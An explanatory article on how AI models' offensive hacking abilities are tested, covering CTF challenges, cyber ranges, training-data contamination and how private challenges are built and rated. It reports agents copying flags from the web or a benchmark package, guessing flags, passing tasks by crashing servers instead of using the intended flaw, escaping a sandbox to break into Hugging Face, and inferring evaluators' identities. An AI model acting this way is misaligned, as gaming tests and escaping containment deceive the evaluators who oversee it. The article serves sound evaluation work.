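# Writing new, private hacking challenges to test the offensive cyber abilities of AI models

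## Hacking tests for AI models and how they become contaminated

Offensive cyber evaluations test how well an AI model can break into computer systems. An evaluator gives the model a hacking task in an isolated environment and records whether it succeeds without human help. A model that can find and exploit security flaws on its own is as useful to an attacker as to a defender, so government institutes, AI developers and specialist firms run these tests to learn how capable a model is before many people can use it.

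The basic unit of testing is the challenge, a format taken from capture-the-flag (CTF) competitions, in which human hackers race to find a secret string, the flag, hidden in a vulnerable system or file. Competitions have produced thousands of these challenges, and players often publish their solutions. Because AI models learn from published text, a model may solve an old challenge only because it has already seen the answer. Some evaluators therefore pay for new challenges and keep them secret.

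### One attempt at a CTF challenge

Evaluators usually test an agent, meaning a model that works in a loop with tools such as a command line. The model writes a command, the surrounding software (the scaffold) runs it and returns the output, and the model chooses its next step. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), joint guidance from the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, similarly defines an agent as at least one generative model plus scaffolding that equips it with tools.

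Suppose the vulnerable target is a small website with a login page. The evaluator starts two containers, which are isolated compartments that each behave like a small computer. One holds the agent and its tools, the other holds the website, and a simulated network connects them. The agent's instructions include the site's address and the goal, which is to find a flag in a stated format.

The agent first checks which services the target is running, loads the pages and reads whatever code the site sends to a browser. It finds that the login form passes anything a visitor types straight to the database. The challenge's author planted this vulnerability so that a solution exists. The agent enters a fragment of database code in place of a user name, gets an error message, adjusts the fragment and tries again. After some failures, the site logs it in as administrator, and it finds the flag on a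 page that only administrators can open. The agent submits this string, and a grading program counts the attempt as solved because the string matches the stored answer.

Other challenges supply a file instead of a server. In a reverse-engineering challenge, the agent receives a compiled program without its source code and must work out what input the program will accept. *Reveree* (Benkraouda, Cai and colleagues, 2026) breaks an attempt into stages: identify the file type, translate the machine code into a readable form, follow the program's logic, recognise the core algorithm, extract the conditions a valid input must meet, and write a small solver that produces the flag.

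The format is appealing largely because it is graded by string match. This needs no human examiner, so an evaluator can run hundreds of attempts and count the successes. Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, a talk about testing at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), names easy automatic grading as the attraction and the all-or-nothing result as the drawback. An agent that works out a program's algorithm but stalls one step short of the flag gets the same zero as an agent that never managed to read the file. Evaluators try to recover some of the lost information by setting checkpoints or by reading the log of everything the agent did.

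AISI's test suite had 95 narrow tasks in the spring of 2026, covering skills such as web exploitation, cryptography and reverse engineering, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The tasks fall into four tiers, from "technical non-expert" to "expert". Each model tries each task several times, and its score is its average success rate. No model could complete an expert task before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at expert tasks 73% of the time, as AISI reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

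### From single challenges to cyber ranges

Even an expert CTF challenge tests skills in isolation. A real intrusion into a company takes dozens of steps across many machines, and an attacker who is good at each step may still lose track of the overall attack. To test the whole sequence, evaluators build cyber ranges, which are simulated networks of several machines where an agent can attempt a multi-step attack.

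CTF challenges and ranges differ partly in their engineering. A typical CTF challenge is at most a few containers on a flat network, where every machine can reach every other, and it nearly always runs Linux. A range needs firewalls between its parts, several operating systems and some dead ends. Ghanem describes building this with full virtual machines on dedicated servers, because containers could not easily host Windows or realistic network monitoring. A range can also judge success by whether the agent caused some effect, such as getting data out of the network, whereas a CTF challenge only checks whether the agent submitted the right string.

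AISI's range "The Last Ones" simulates an attack on a corporate network in which the agent has to take sensitive data from a protected internal database. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the attack as 32 steps grouped into nine milestones, including scouting the network, stealing credentials and moving from one machine to the next. The evaluators count completed steps, so they can measure progress even when a run fails. AISI estimates that the whole attack would take a human 20 hours. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and averaging 22 of the 32 steps. The following month, AISI reported that a newer version finished it in 6 of 10 attempts and also completed "Cooling Tower", a range built around industrial control systems, in 3 of 10.

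Those two ranges are easier than most real targets because the agent starts with a foothold inside the network, nobody is defending it, and there is no penalty for setting off an alarm. AISI therefore built a harder range, "Zero Energy", with the US security company SpecterOps, and published results on 1 December 2026. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes a hardened company network with no planted attack path. The agents had to gain control of the research division's Windows systems and prove it by recovering one administrator's password hash (a scrambled form of the password). Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, did so in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

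The result should be discounted somewhat because the range had automated protection but no staff responding to alerts, and a misconfigured router gave the agents a better starting position than AISI had intended. The result is still a large step beyond hacking a website with a planted flaw. It also shows how quickly a test can stop separating the best models. On Zero Energy, the two Astra models differed only in effort, with the newer one taking a median of 15.4 hours and $168 per run and the older one 42.6 hours and $429.

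### Who runs the tests, and what depends on them

AISI has tracked the cyber abilities of AI models since 2023. It often gets access to a model only shortly before release, which Ghanem gives as one reason AISI committed early to automated tests.

Its US counterpart is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In July 2026 it was still publishing as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and its earlier evaluations carry those initials. By October it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), in line with the federal government's switch from "artificial intelligence" to "super intelligence" (Terrill, 2026, *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*). According to NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, its remit includes assessing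 foreign systems and leading unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, with cybersecurity listed first. NIST announced in May 2026 that agreements with developers let the center test models before public release.

The two institutes also work together. In July they published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. It is less clear how much CAISI will keep publishing. In a letter of 26 June, the Office of Senator Budd (2026) raised reports that CAISI had been ordered to stop publishing its test findings. The Kimi K3 assessment came out four weeks later, so if there was such an order, it did not cover everything. Part of the US effort was set to become secret in any case, since federal agencies had until 1 August to set up a classified benchmarking process, according to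 Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests*.

Developers test their own models and also hire outsiders. The best known is Irregular, formerly Pattern Labs, which works with OpenAI, Anthropic and several governments. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes three test suites that give a fair picture of the range of current methods. The first has 22 well-scoped single tasks, of which the model solved 20 at least once. The second has ten long scenarios that each require a complete attack, and the model's average success rate was 59%. The third sets 226 objectives against real, current software and hardware with no planted flaws. Astra achieved 86 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 34, but neither achieved any in the hardest category. Other firms that build offensive cyber benchmarks include Wiz and Vals AI, according to Axios.

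Test results can affect how a model is developed and released. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its internal rulebook for dangerous capabilities, rates each model's cyber ability. The top rating, "Critical", applies if a model can by itself develop working exploits for previously unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems, or if it can plan and carry out a novel attack on hardened targets given only a high-level goal. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that internal evaluations and expert assessments of Astra meant it could no longer rule out this rating. It paused internal work with the model that did not meet stricter security controls. By 1 September it had concluded that Astra was Critical and had delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened its safeguards, as *Path to Astra*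 (2026) explains. OpenAI released Astra two days later, and its *Safety overview* (2026) confirmed the rating. An inflated score could have caused these restrictions and delays unnecessarily. A developer that suspects all scores are inflated, however, might approve a dangerous model.

### Training-data contamination and test-time leaks

String-match grading checks only the flag the agent submits, not how the agent obtained it. This limitation matters more than the all-or-nothing result.

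Training-data contamination occurs when the data a model learned from includes a test task or its solution, so the model may remember the answer instead of working it out. To check for this, Benkraouda and colleagues asked models for a challenge's flag after showing them only the written description, without the program they would have needed to analyse. Models reproduced flags from picoCTF, a competition for beginners. A flag can't be derived from the description alone, so the models had almost certainly memorised them. The check can also miss contamination, because a model that remembers how to solve a challenge but not the exact flag would fail the check and still have an advantage on the real test.

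In the same experiment, the researchers found almost no recall on challenges from NYU CTF Bench, another public collection. When they renamed or reworded challenges, models still solved most of those they had solved before. So models do not necessarily memorise published challenges, and they can solve many of the challenges in a contaminated test without recalling the answers, though it is hard to know how many.

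A test-time leak is access to a task's solution during the test. *CTFusion* (Lee, Bae and Yun, 2026) deliberately allowed such leaks by giving an existing hacking agent a web search tool and running it on 180 challenges from NYU CTF Bench. The agent's success rate rose from 12.59% to 24.07%. The logs contained 63 cases in which it had copied the flag from an outside source and eight in which it had followed a published solution. In one run it installed the benchmark's software package, which contained every answer, and printed the flag. The percentages match 68 and 130 solves out of 540 (three models on 180 challenges), a gain of 62, so copying could account for nearly all of the improvement. Human players also search the web during competitions to read up on techniques, so searching is not cheating in itself, but it spoils the measurement when it turns up the answer to the task being tested.

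Solutions can leak even when agents are cut off from the internet. CAISI, which calls these leaks "solution contamination", once found that agents had discovered a flag in a configuration file that contained it by accident and was accessible from inside the test environment. A capable enough agent may also get back online. *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes how, in July 2026, an agent running on OpenAI models escaped its test environment while pursuing a cyber benchmark and broke into Hugging Face, an online hub for AI models and datasets.

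Old competition challenges are open to both problems because their solutions become public once the event ends. Players and organisers post write-ups, step-by-step accounts that often include the flag. A search engine can return these write-ups during a test, and developers may collect them for training, sometimes deliberately. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) describes write-ups as a main source of training data for some hacking agents, because they are long, well-reasoned records of how to solve such problems, and warns that training and test tasks can then come from the same competitions. Ghanem calls public challenges "effectively leaked online". AISI adapted some anyway, because hundreds of people had already attempted them and their results showed how hard each one was for humans.

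It is hard to tell how much contamination inflates scores. Lee and colleagues also entered agents in five live competitions, where no solutions existed yet. The agents solved 6.3% of those challenges, compared with 14.4% of the old ones. Contamination probably explains part of the gap, but the live challenges may also have been harder, and the models, such as GPT-4.1, were already dated. The researchers also tested two models by telling the agent not to use prior knowledge of the task, and solves fell from 49 to 35 out of 360. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because an instruction cannot make a model forget what it has learned and may also have discouraged legitimate attempts.

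Contamination is even harder to detect in a single solve. A careful reader can find a web search in the log, but recall may leave no trace. A model that remembers the solution may take a few plausible steps and reach the right idea suspiciously fast, or proceed just as an expert would. Memorised material is easy to mistake for reasoning, and existing statistical detectors assess a benchmark as a whole rather than individual solves, as *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026) points out.

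OpenAI had this doubt during the assessment that ended in Astra's Critical rating. The model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a benchmark in which models must produce working exploits of known vulnerabilities. Citing contamination concerns, OpenAI then built an internal version from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine of the Chrome browser. Astra again far outperformed its predecessor, so memorization is unlikely to explain its lead. But the flaws were already public, and an agent with web access could still have looked them up.

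## What "new" and "private" mean, and why evaluators pay for both

Newness and secrecy guard against different problems, and a challenge can have either one alone. They are easy to confuse because evaluators usually want both. For example, OpenAI's rebuilt version of ExploitBench was new to Astra but not secret, because it used only flaws disclosed after the model's knowledge cutoff, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

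A challenge is novel if its author wrote it for the assessment and did not adapt it from a published one. It is private if nobody has published its text, files or solution, and the people who have them share them only under restrictions. When the author finishes a novel challenge, no solution exists for a model to have learned or for an agent to find. Keeping the challenge private helps prevent them from getting one later.

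Suppose an author writes a challenge in March and posts it online with its solution. A model whose training data ended in February cannot have memorised it, but a model trained that summer may have, and the challenge is then no better a test of that model than an old competition task. Leaks at test time can start even sooner, because any agent with web access can read the solution once it is online, including an agent running on the February model.

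In November 2025, CAISI reviewed its old test logs for cases where models had looked up answers online while attempting Cybench, a public set of 40 competition challenges compiled by Stanford researchers. It found three cases in which GPT-5 had solved a challenge using a flag or walkthrough from the web, and one in which OpenAI's o3 had. It found none for the other models, which included Claude Opus 4 and GPT-4o. Four cases is not many, but CAISI notes that GPT-5 and o3 were among the newer and more capable models, so the problem will probably grow as agents get better at searching.

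A new challenge has no existing solutions, and keeping it private stops later ones from spreading. An evaluator who wants to use the same challenge on next year's models needs both. Neither helps if the evaluator leaves the answer in the test environment by mistake, as CAISI once did, or builds a grader that accepts wrong answers.

### New tasks can use old techniques

Most freshly written challenges are new only in the sense that they are new instances of old techniques. In the earlier example of a website with a vulnerable login form, an author could build the site from scratch, so no model would have seen it. But the attack on it is SQL injection, which introductory web security courses teach.

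Irregular builds this distinction into its difficulty scale. Its Easy challenges put common vulnerabilities in a context where nobody has used them before. Its Expert challenges may require obscure attack routes or new exploitation methods.

The UK institute's challenges from 2024 also relied on known methods. US AISI and UK AISI (2024), as the institutes were then called, described six examples from the UK set in their joint test of OpenAI's o1 model. The examples include three methods covered in security textbooks. One is forging a security certificate so that a server appears to be at a safe address. Another is corrupting the records that translate web addresses into network addresses, so that victims end up at the wrong site. The third is breaking out of a "chroot jail", a restricted corner of a computer's file system.

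New websites with textbook flaws are fine for most purposes, because much real hacking consists of applying known methods to a system the attacker has not seen before. A high score on them shows that the model can recognise and apply known methods on an unfamiliar target. It is much weaker evidence that the model could devise an attack nobody has described, which is part of what OpenAI's Critical rating is about.

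It is also hard to tell a new instance from a disguised old one. Cosmetic changes, such as the renaming and rewording that Benkraouda and colleagues tried, don't make a task new in any useful sense. A better test is whether someone could solve the challenge by following the write-up of an older one step by step. If so, it is effectively a copy, even if it was written recently. If the write-up gives only the general idea, and the solver still has to find where it applies and make it work, the challenge counts as new. Authors can write copies without meaning to. Ghanem observes that many purpose-built challenges are inspired by what already exists.

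### Cases that strain the definitions

An evaluator could copy an old competition challenge to a locked server and tell nobody which one it was. The copy would be private, but the original and its write-ups would still be online, so a model could have learned the solution and an agent could look it up. The secrecy would still have the smaller benefit of preventing a developer from training a model for the specific tasks in the test.

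In CVE-Bench, an agent must exploit known software vulnerabilities, each with an entry in the public CVE catalogue. CAISI uses a non-public version that combines some of the public tasks with additional private ones. The set as a whole is private, but only the additional tasks can be new, and an average over the whole set doesn't show how a model performed on those tasks alone. If the additional tasks follow the benchmark's format, they also involve flaws that other people have already documented, so a model could know a good deal about a flaw without ever having seen the task.

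The Catastrophic Cyber Capabilities Benchmark (3CB) is new but not private. It has 15 original challenges, written so that models could not have memorised them from earlier competitions, which were then published in a public code repository. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 75% and GPT-4o scored 73%. Memorisation is unlikely to explain those scores, because the challenges were new at the time. It would be a much more likely explanation for a high score today, since developers have had years to collect the repository as training data, so the same tasks now provide weaker evidence of a model's ability.

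Targets with no planted flaw are harder to classify, because they have no author's solution to keep secret. Examples include the Zero Energy range in AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) and FrontierCyber, Irregular's suite of real products. The software in such a target may be decades old and its known flaws thoroughly documented, but the attack path has to be new. The evaluator may be able to judge whether it is new only after seeing how the model got in.

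### The argument for commissioning

The case for paying people to write secret challenges rests on four claims:

1. Models may have memorised public tasks or their solutions.
2. Success that comes from memory misstates how well a model would do on systems it has not seen.
3. New, private tasks remove this error.
4. Removing it is worth what the tasks cost.

Memorisation may be rarer than this argument suggests. There was almost no recall on NYU CTF Bench, and CAISI concluded that successful cheating of the kinds it looked for was relatively rare on most of its benchmarks. But even if memorisation is rare, the argument holds as long as evaluators can't tell how much there is. OpenAI's experience with ExploitBench shows why this matters in practice.

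Each ExploitBench task comes with a description of the flaw and the patch that fixed it. OpenAI reports that in one task, Astra failed to exploit the intended flaw. It then recalled a different V8 flaw from 2024, sketched an attack based on it and ran its own code on the target. That earns full credit under the benchmark's scoring rules.

This episode also supports an objection to the claim that recall distorts measurements of ability. Astra did break into the target, and an attacker would not care whether the idea came from reasoning or from recall. Many organisations run old software with documented flaws, so a model that remembers thousands of those flaws is dangerous for that reason alone.

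The objection is valid but incomplete, so evaluators should not try to strip out everything a model knows. But what a model remembers varies in usefulness. A memorised technique is useful almost everywhere, a memorised exploit works only on systems whose owners have not installed the fix, and a memorised flag is worthless outside the test. OpenAI's Critical rating depends largely on whether a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-defended systems, and a perfect score on 41 historical V8 flaws could be badly misleading about that.

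The score had correctly indicated that Astra was ahead. Astra kept its lead on the newer flaws, and it also found and used two previously unknown vulnerabilities. But OpenAI had this evidence only because it had built the newer set.

New, private tasks avoid contamination for as long as they stay secret, but they can introduce other errors. Hundreds of players may have worked through a competition challenge and complained about its faults, while only a few people have seen a secret one. Even well-used public tasks need repairs. US AISI and UK AISI note that the US institute had to fix bugs in some of the Cybench challenges before testing o1.

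Secrecy did not stop models from passing tasks in CAISI's non-public CVE-Bench without exploiting the intended vulnerability. An agent proves that its exploit works by causing a specified effect on the target server, such as making it stop responding. In one task, the agent was supposed to send a request that would put the server into an infinite loop. GPT-4o instead sent an endless stream of random data until the server went down, and the grader accepted this as a solution. CAISI found that several other models, including Claude Opus 4 and o3, had also bypassed the intended vulnerability on some tasks. An update to the public CVE-Bench had meanwhile closed several loopholes, and CAISI planned to adopt it.

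Still, an evaluator can find errors like these. CAISI caught them by running an automated reader over its logs and having people confirm what it flagged. A model that recalls an answer may leave no trace of this in the log. If evaluators check carefully, they are better off with errors they can catch than with one that nobody can measure.

The claim about cost is the hardest to defend in general, because there are cheaper ways to get tasks that a model has not seen. An evaluator can enter agents in live competitions, as Lee and colleagues did, or use recently disclosed flaws, as OpenAI did. Old public challenges also already come with human results, whereas Ghanem says AISI put effort into collecting them for its custom challenges.

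The cheaper options also have limits. Organisers choose when competitions take place, and the dates may not fit the short window that AISI gets before a release. Once the solutions are public, an evaluator can't safely reuse the tasks to compare the next model with the last. Recently disclosed flaws become unsuitable for later models in the same way. A private set that doesn't leak can be used to test several generations of models, which spreads its cost.

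That makes commissioning easiest to justify when a result could delay a release or trigger expensive safeguards, and harder for routine tracking, where a rough comparison between models is often good enough.

### Reasons that have nothing to do with contamination

AISI would probably have commissioned challenges even if no model had ever memorised one. It ordered its first custom CTF challenges before it began adapting public ones, which Ghanem explains as a bet that the institute had a better understanding than competition organisers of the risks it wanted to model. In the o1 report, US AISI and UK AISI likewise say first that private tasks help capture specific, plausible misuse scenarios, and then that they reduce the risk of tasks appearing in training data.

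Competition organisers write challenges for players, who want an interesting puzzle. A real intrusion involves a lot of tedious work, such as mapping a network and ruling out false leads, and organisers have little reason to include it. Ghanem thinks this dull work probably includes many of the bottlenecks that AISI most wants to measure. An evaluator worried about attacks on company networks therefore can't expect to find the right test in a competition archive, even if no model has seen it.

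OpenAI's internal Sandbox Bench consists of 22 CTF-style challenges based on the types of software found in its own systems: runtimes, which execute programs; parsers, which read files; and proxies, which control outgoing traffic. OpenAI wants to learn which of these first-layer defences need strengthening, which no public competition would have shown. Astra solved 10 of the 22 challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved one.

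Evaluators may write new tasks to fit a threat model, but that alone is no reason to keep them private. 3CB was also designed for coverage, with at least one technique from each of the 14 categories in MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' methods. 3CB still published the whole set of challenges.

Evaluators also commission new challenges because the public ones have become too easy. Claude Mythos Preview solved every Cybench challenge it was given in every trial, according to the newsletter kenhuangus's account of Anthropic's system card. Once a model does that, the benchmark can't show whether its successor is better. For this reason, AISI has been building progressively harder evaluations since 2023.

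But writing a task in secret does not make it hard. Most of the UK institute's tasks in 2024 were at the two lowest levels of its scale, and only two reached expert level. US AISI and UK AISI say that tests of what a nation state could do are inherently difficult to automate, because such attackers are so sophisticated and well funded. Private sets can also become too easy. Anthropic said that Mythos Preview had saturated nearly all of its internal evaluations and the external ones it knew of, and OpenAI has retired its internal CTF set because models had saturated it.

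Publishing a challenge can be dangerous, which is a reason to keep it private but not a reason to write a new one. All but one of the vulnerabilities in Sandbox Bench are zero-days, meaning flaws that the software's maintainers did not know about. OpenAI is withholding the names of the affected software while it reports the flaws, because publishing the challenges now would show attackers where to look.

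This reasoning applies much less to an ordinary CTF challenge. If the author has invented a small program and planted a textbook flaw in it, publishing the challenge endangers nobody, because the program has no real users. Publishing tests on current products is dangerous, and publishing detailed replicas of particular networks may be too. The classified benchmarking process that US agencies were due to set up by August 2026 would restrict access further.

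### What evaluators use in practice

None of the major evaluators relies only on new, private challenges. In the December 2024 test of o1, UK AISI used 47 challenges. Experts inside and outside the institute developed 32 of them privately, and the other 15 came from CSAW, a public competition. US AISI used only Cybench, which is public. Both institutes say they included public tasks because these come with human results.

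o1 did better against its rivals on the public set. It solved 45% of the Cybench tasks at least once in ten attempts, compared with 35% for the best of the other models. On the easiest level of the UK set, it solved 79%, compared with 90% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It is tempting to read this as a sign that o1 had memorised some of Cybench, but the evidence is too weak. The UK differences were within the margin of error, and the two sets test different skills. Separate scores for the 15 public and 32 private UK tasks would be more informative, but the two institutes break down the results only by skill and difficulty. With so few tasks, even that comparison would be noisy.

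Irregular comes closer to using only new challenges. It lists "Pristine Challenges" as one of three design principles for its cyber tests, alongside broad skill coverage and objective measures of success. Because models tend to memorise open datasets, it develops most of its challenges in-house instead of basing them on public ones. At OpenAI's request, Irregular used its internal suite to test GPT-5 on evasion, network exploitation and vulnerability discovery.

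Even for Astra, the first model it rated Critical, OpenAI used four public benchmarks in its automated cyber tests, along with two internal ones, Sandbox Bench and the refreshed version of ExploitBench. Its reliance on public benchmarks is less of a weakness because it also had expert assessments and Irregular's testing. OpenAI's experts also watched Astra find and exploit unknown flaws in a browser and an operating system, with no human guidance on where to look.

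SRE-Bench, one of the four public benchmarks, shows that "private" can be ambiguous. It tests reverse engineering on 262 compiled programs, which its developers produced from 19 privately developed originals so that models could not have seen the source code. "Privately developed" describes how the programs were created, not who can obtain them now, and OpenAI counts the benchmark as public. Astra solved 99.2% of the tasks within four attempts, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 68.7%. Those scores are good evidence of skill if the originals and their solutions have not circulated, and will become weaker evidence if they do.

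"Internal" is ambiguous too. Anthropic says that Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 match or exceed the cyber performance of Mythos 5 across its "internal evaluation suite". The cyber evaluations it reports for the new models include ExploitBench and ExploitGym, which are public. If they belong to the suite, "internal" means only that Anthropic runs the tests itself, and the overall result combines tasks no outsider has seen with public tasks that any developer could have trained on.

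## How a challenge is written, tested and rated

Few people see a private challenge, so its author has to find most of its faults before it is used to test a model. Much of the work is therefore checking that the intended solution works and that there is no easier one.

In an invented example, a website handles invoices for small businesses. A flaw lets one customer open another customer's document, which contains the flag.

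### Choosing a threat and building the target

The author first decides which attacker the challenge should represent, in this case a criminal who signs up to the invoicing service as an ordinary customer and wants to read other customers' bills. The skill to test is spotting an access-control flaw, where a program checks who a visitor is but not what that visitor may see.

Irregular ties each of its challenges to one or more of five skill areas: reconnaissance, writing tools and malware, running tools, avoiding detection, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. The invoicing site challenge belongs to the last area. In challenges of this type, Irregular tries to rule out other solutions, such as stealing a password and logging in as an existing user. If the agent could guess a password, solving the challenge would not show that it can find access-control flaws, so the author gives every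 fictional customer a long random one.

The site needs enough ordinary content to hide one flaw. The author writes a login page, a list of invoices, a search box and a page that produces printable copies, then invents a few customers with plausible bills. The agent gets a login for one of these customers and a copy of the site's source code, so it mostly has to read. If the author chose not to supply the code, the agent would have to explore the site to work out how it behaves.

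The author then plants the flaw. Every page checks that the visitor has logged in, and the page that displays an invoice also checks that the invoice belongs to that visitor. The page for printable copies omits this second check, so a customer can get a printable copy of somebody else's invoice. The omission should look like a busy programmer's mistake, with no comment in the code to give it away. The author has to write the rest of the site more carefully than usual, because an accidental second flaw would be another way to reach the flag.

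### The flag, the package and the reference solution

The author puts the flag in the notes field of an invoice that belongs to a different customer. Irregular usually makes its flags random strings of hexadecimal characters (the digits 0 to 9 and the letters a to f). A string of 32 such characters has 16³², or about 3.4 × 10³⁸, possible values, so guessing it is hopeless. When CAISI reviewed its Cybench logs, it found that every model had tried to guess the flag on at least one task, and some had done so in most of their attempts. The models typically combined words and clues from the task description, and no guess succeeded.

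Even a flag that nobody can guess is useless if the agent can find it without solving the challenge. In the example, the agent has the site's source code. If that copy includes the file that fills the database with sample invoices, the agent can read the flag there. CAISI's Cybench leak happened in a similar way, through a configuration file. A safer design generates the flag when the target starts up and writes it only to the database.

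The grading rule makes the flag's location matter even more. Irregular counts a run as successful if the flag appears anywhere in the agent's commands, their output or the model's own text. This credits an agent that finds the flag but forgets to submit it, but it would also credit one that printed a whole folder of files and never noticed the flag among them.

To package the challenge, the author puts the website and the agent's tools in separate containers and cuts both off from the internet. The author's notes, the solution and the code's revision history have to stay out of the package. Anything that identifies the evaluator should stay out too, but this can be hard to achieve. In April 2026, AISI described putting an open-source agent called OpenClaw in an isolated environment on its research platform. Despite the institute's initial countermeasures, the agent identified AISI by name,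 inferred who one of its human operators was and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research.

The package also includes the agent's instructions. Irregular supplies a goal, details of the environment and directions for using the tools. It also limits how many times the agent can interact with the environment. For the invoicing site, the instructions would give the site's address, the login and the goal. Their wording affects the difficulty. The challenge is easier if the agent is told to "find the flag in another customer's invoice" rather than "find the flag on this website", because it then knows roughly where to look and has less to discover for itself.

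The reference solution is a short program that logs in as the first customer, requests the second customer's printable invoice and reads out the flag. The author should run it on the finished package, because a solution that works on the author's computer may fail once the site is in a container. It is also worthwhile to run the program again with the missing check restored. If it still gets the flag, the flag can be reached without the planted flaw.

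The reference solution only proves that one route works. To find others, the author needs people and models that have not seen the answer.

### Rating the difficulty

Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE* describes two usual ways to rate a challenge's difficulty. The author can judge it, as the organisers of NYU's competition do when they assign each challenge up to 500 points, or people can attempt the challenge. Cybench, for example, uses the time the first team needed in the original competition. A new private challenge has no competition record, and authors may disagree about whether a challenge is "medium" or "hard".

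Irregular designed SOLVE (Scoring Obstacle Levels in Vulnerabilities & Exploits) to make difficulty ratings more consistent. A rater who already knows the solution answers set questions about four components, and each component gets a score from 0 to 10. The scores in this table are invented examples of how a rater might score the invoicing site.

| Component | What the rater considers | Invoicing site |
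|---|---|---|
| Code analysis | How readable, complicated and long the code is, and how much of it an attacker can reach | 2: short, clear code |
| Vulnerability discovery | How complicated the flaw is, how many types of bug it involves, and whether it sits in one place or several | 3: one flaw in one place, but a missing line is easy to overlook |
| Exploit development | How complicated the attack is, how many techniques it needs, and how hard it is to deliver | 1: one altered request |
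| Expert knowledge | How much specialist knowledge the solver needs | 0: none |

SOLVE combines these scores with a variation of a "smooth maximum", a function whose result stays close to the highest input. A textbook version raises e to the power of each score, adds the results and takes the natural logarithm. For the invoicing site this gives ln(e² + e³ + e¹ + e⁰) ≈ 3.4, compared with an average of 1.5. Irregular's variation may give a somewhat different number.

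Suppose the site scrambled its invoice numbers with weak encryption that the solver had to break, which raised the expert knowledge score to 8. The average would rise only to 3.5, but the smooth maximum would jump to 8.0. That jump makes sense because a solver who can't break the encryption will never reach the flag, however easy the other steps are.

Irregular suggests calling scores below 4 Easy, 4 to 6.9 Medium, 7 to 8.9 Hard and 9 or above Expert, so the invoicing site, at 3.4, would be Easy. Practitioners with limited experience should be able to solve Easy challenges. Medium ones take several steps, such as combining two vulnerabilities. Hard ones require different kinds of insight and some difficult implementation, and can be difficult even for experienced practitioners. Expert ones involve complex chains of flaws and should challenge even top specialists. Irregular's own suite adds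 a fifth level, Strawman, for simple tasks that check whether a model can follow instructions at all.

AISI names its difficulty tiers after levels of human skill, which are easier for officials to interpret than a score out of ten. For example, its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* states that models completed apprentice-level cyber tasks half the time on average, up from just over 10% in early 2024.

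Irregular tested SOLVE on 16 challenges from DownUnderCTF 2023, an Australian competition with 2,073 registered teams. The scores explained about 83% of the variation in how many teams solved each challenge and about 72% of the variation in how quickly the first team did, with both measured on logarithmic scales. These are good results, since either competition statistic explains only 88% of the variation in the other. But the sample was small, Irregular selected and scored the challenges itself, and a few were clear outliers. Irregular also considers SOLVE only comparable to the competition's own simple labels, which ranged from beginner to hard. SOLVE's main advantages are that scores from different sources mean roughly the same thing and that its components show where the difficulty lies.

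The published version of SOLVE covers only challenges in which the solver has the code and must find and exploit a flaw, so the invoicing site would not qualify if its author withheld the code. SOLVE also can't rate a flaw the rater doesn't know about, which excludes targets with no planted flaw. Because the raters' answers are judgements, two experts may score the same challenge differently.

A challenge may be hard for people but easy for models, which is the bigger problem for AI testing. Long code raises a SOLVE score, but a person might need days to read 50,000 lines that a model can read in minutes. Irregular acknowledges that difficulty for humans and for models may differ significantly. A SOLVE score is therefore better treated as an estimate of the human skill a challenge demands than as a prediction of which models will fail.

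### Human baselines and partial credit

A rating is only an estimate until people attempt the challenge, as Ghanem says they do with custom challenges at AISI. For a fair comparison with models, human testers need the same instructions, login and source code as the agent.

Suppose five security professionals try the invoicing site. Four find the flag through the printable copies within an hour, which supports the Easy rating. The fifth notices that the password-reset page accepts any customer's name and takes over the second customer's account without looking at the printable copies. The author now has to fix a flaw that neither the reference solution nor the SOLVE score would have revealed.

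A small baseline of solving times from hired testers can be better than a large one from a competition. Irregular notes that a competing team's solving time depends on when it chose to start, how many points the challenge was worth and the team's time zone. The time may also include waiting for a long computation to finish. An evaluator who hires testers can control most of these factors, although a baseline from five people will still be rough. Irregular designed SOLVE partly because testing every challenge on humans is costly.

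Errors in human baselines can also distort estimates of AI progress. AISI uses expert solving times to estimate a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in human time, that the model can complete at a given success rate. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, AISI estimated in February 2026 that the horizon at 80% reliability had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024; its earlier estimate was 8 months. If testers took twice as long as they should on every task, all the horizons would double but the doubling time would stay the same. If they were too slow only on the hardest tasks, progress would look faster than it was.

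The author may also add checkpoints, which are steps that earn partial credit. Natural checkpoints for the invoicing site are logging in, requesting a printable copy, requesting another customer's copy, and obtaining the flag. The site's log can confirm the first three.

Noticing that the ownership check is missing would be a poor checkpoint, because only the agent's written reasoning would show it. Irregular reports that models often mention the correct technique and then drop it for a completely different one. Giving credit for a mention would also reward models that list every possible attack. Irregular prefers objective success measures partly to keep such judgements out of the score.

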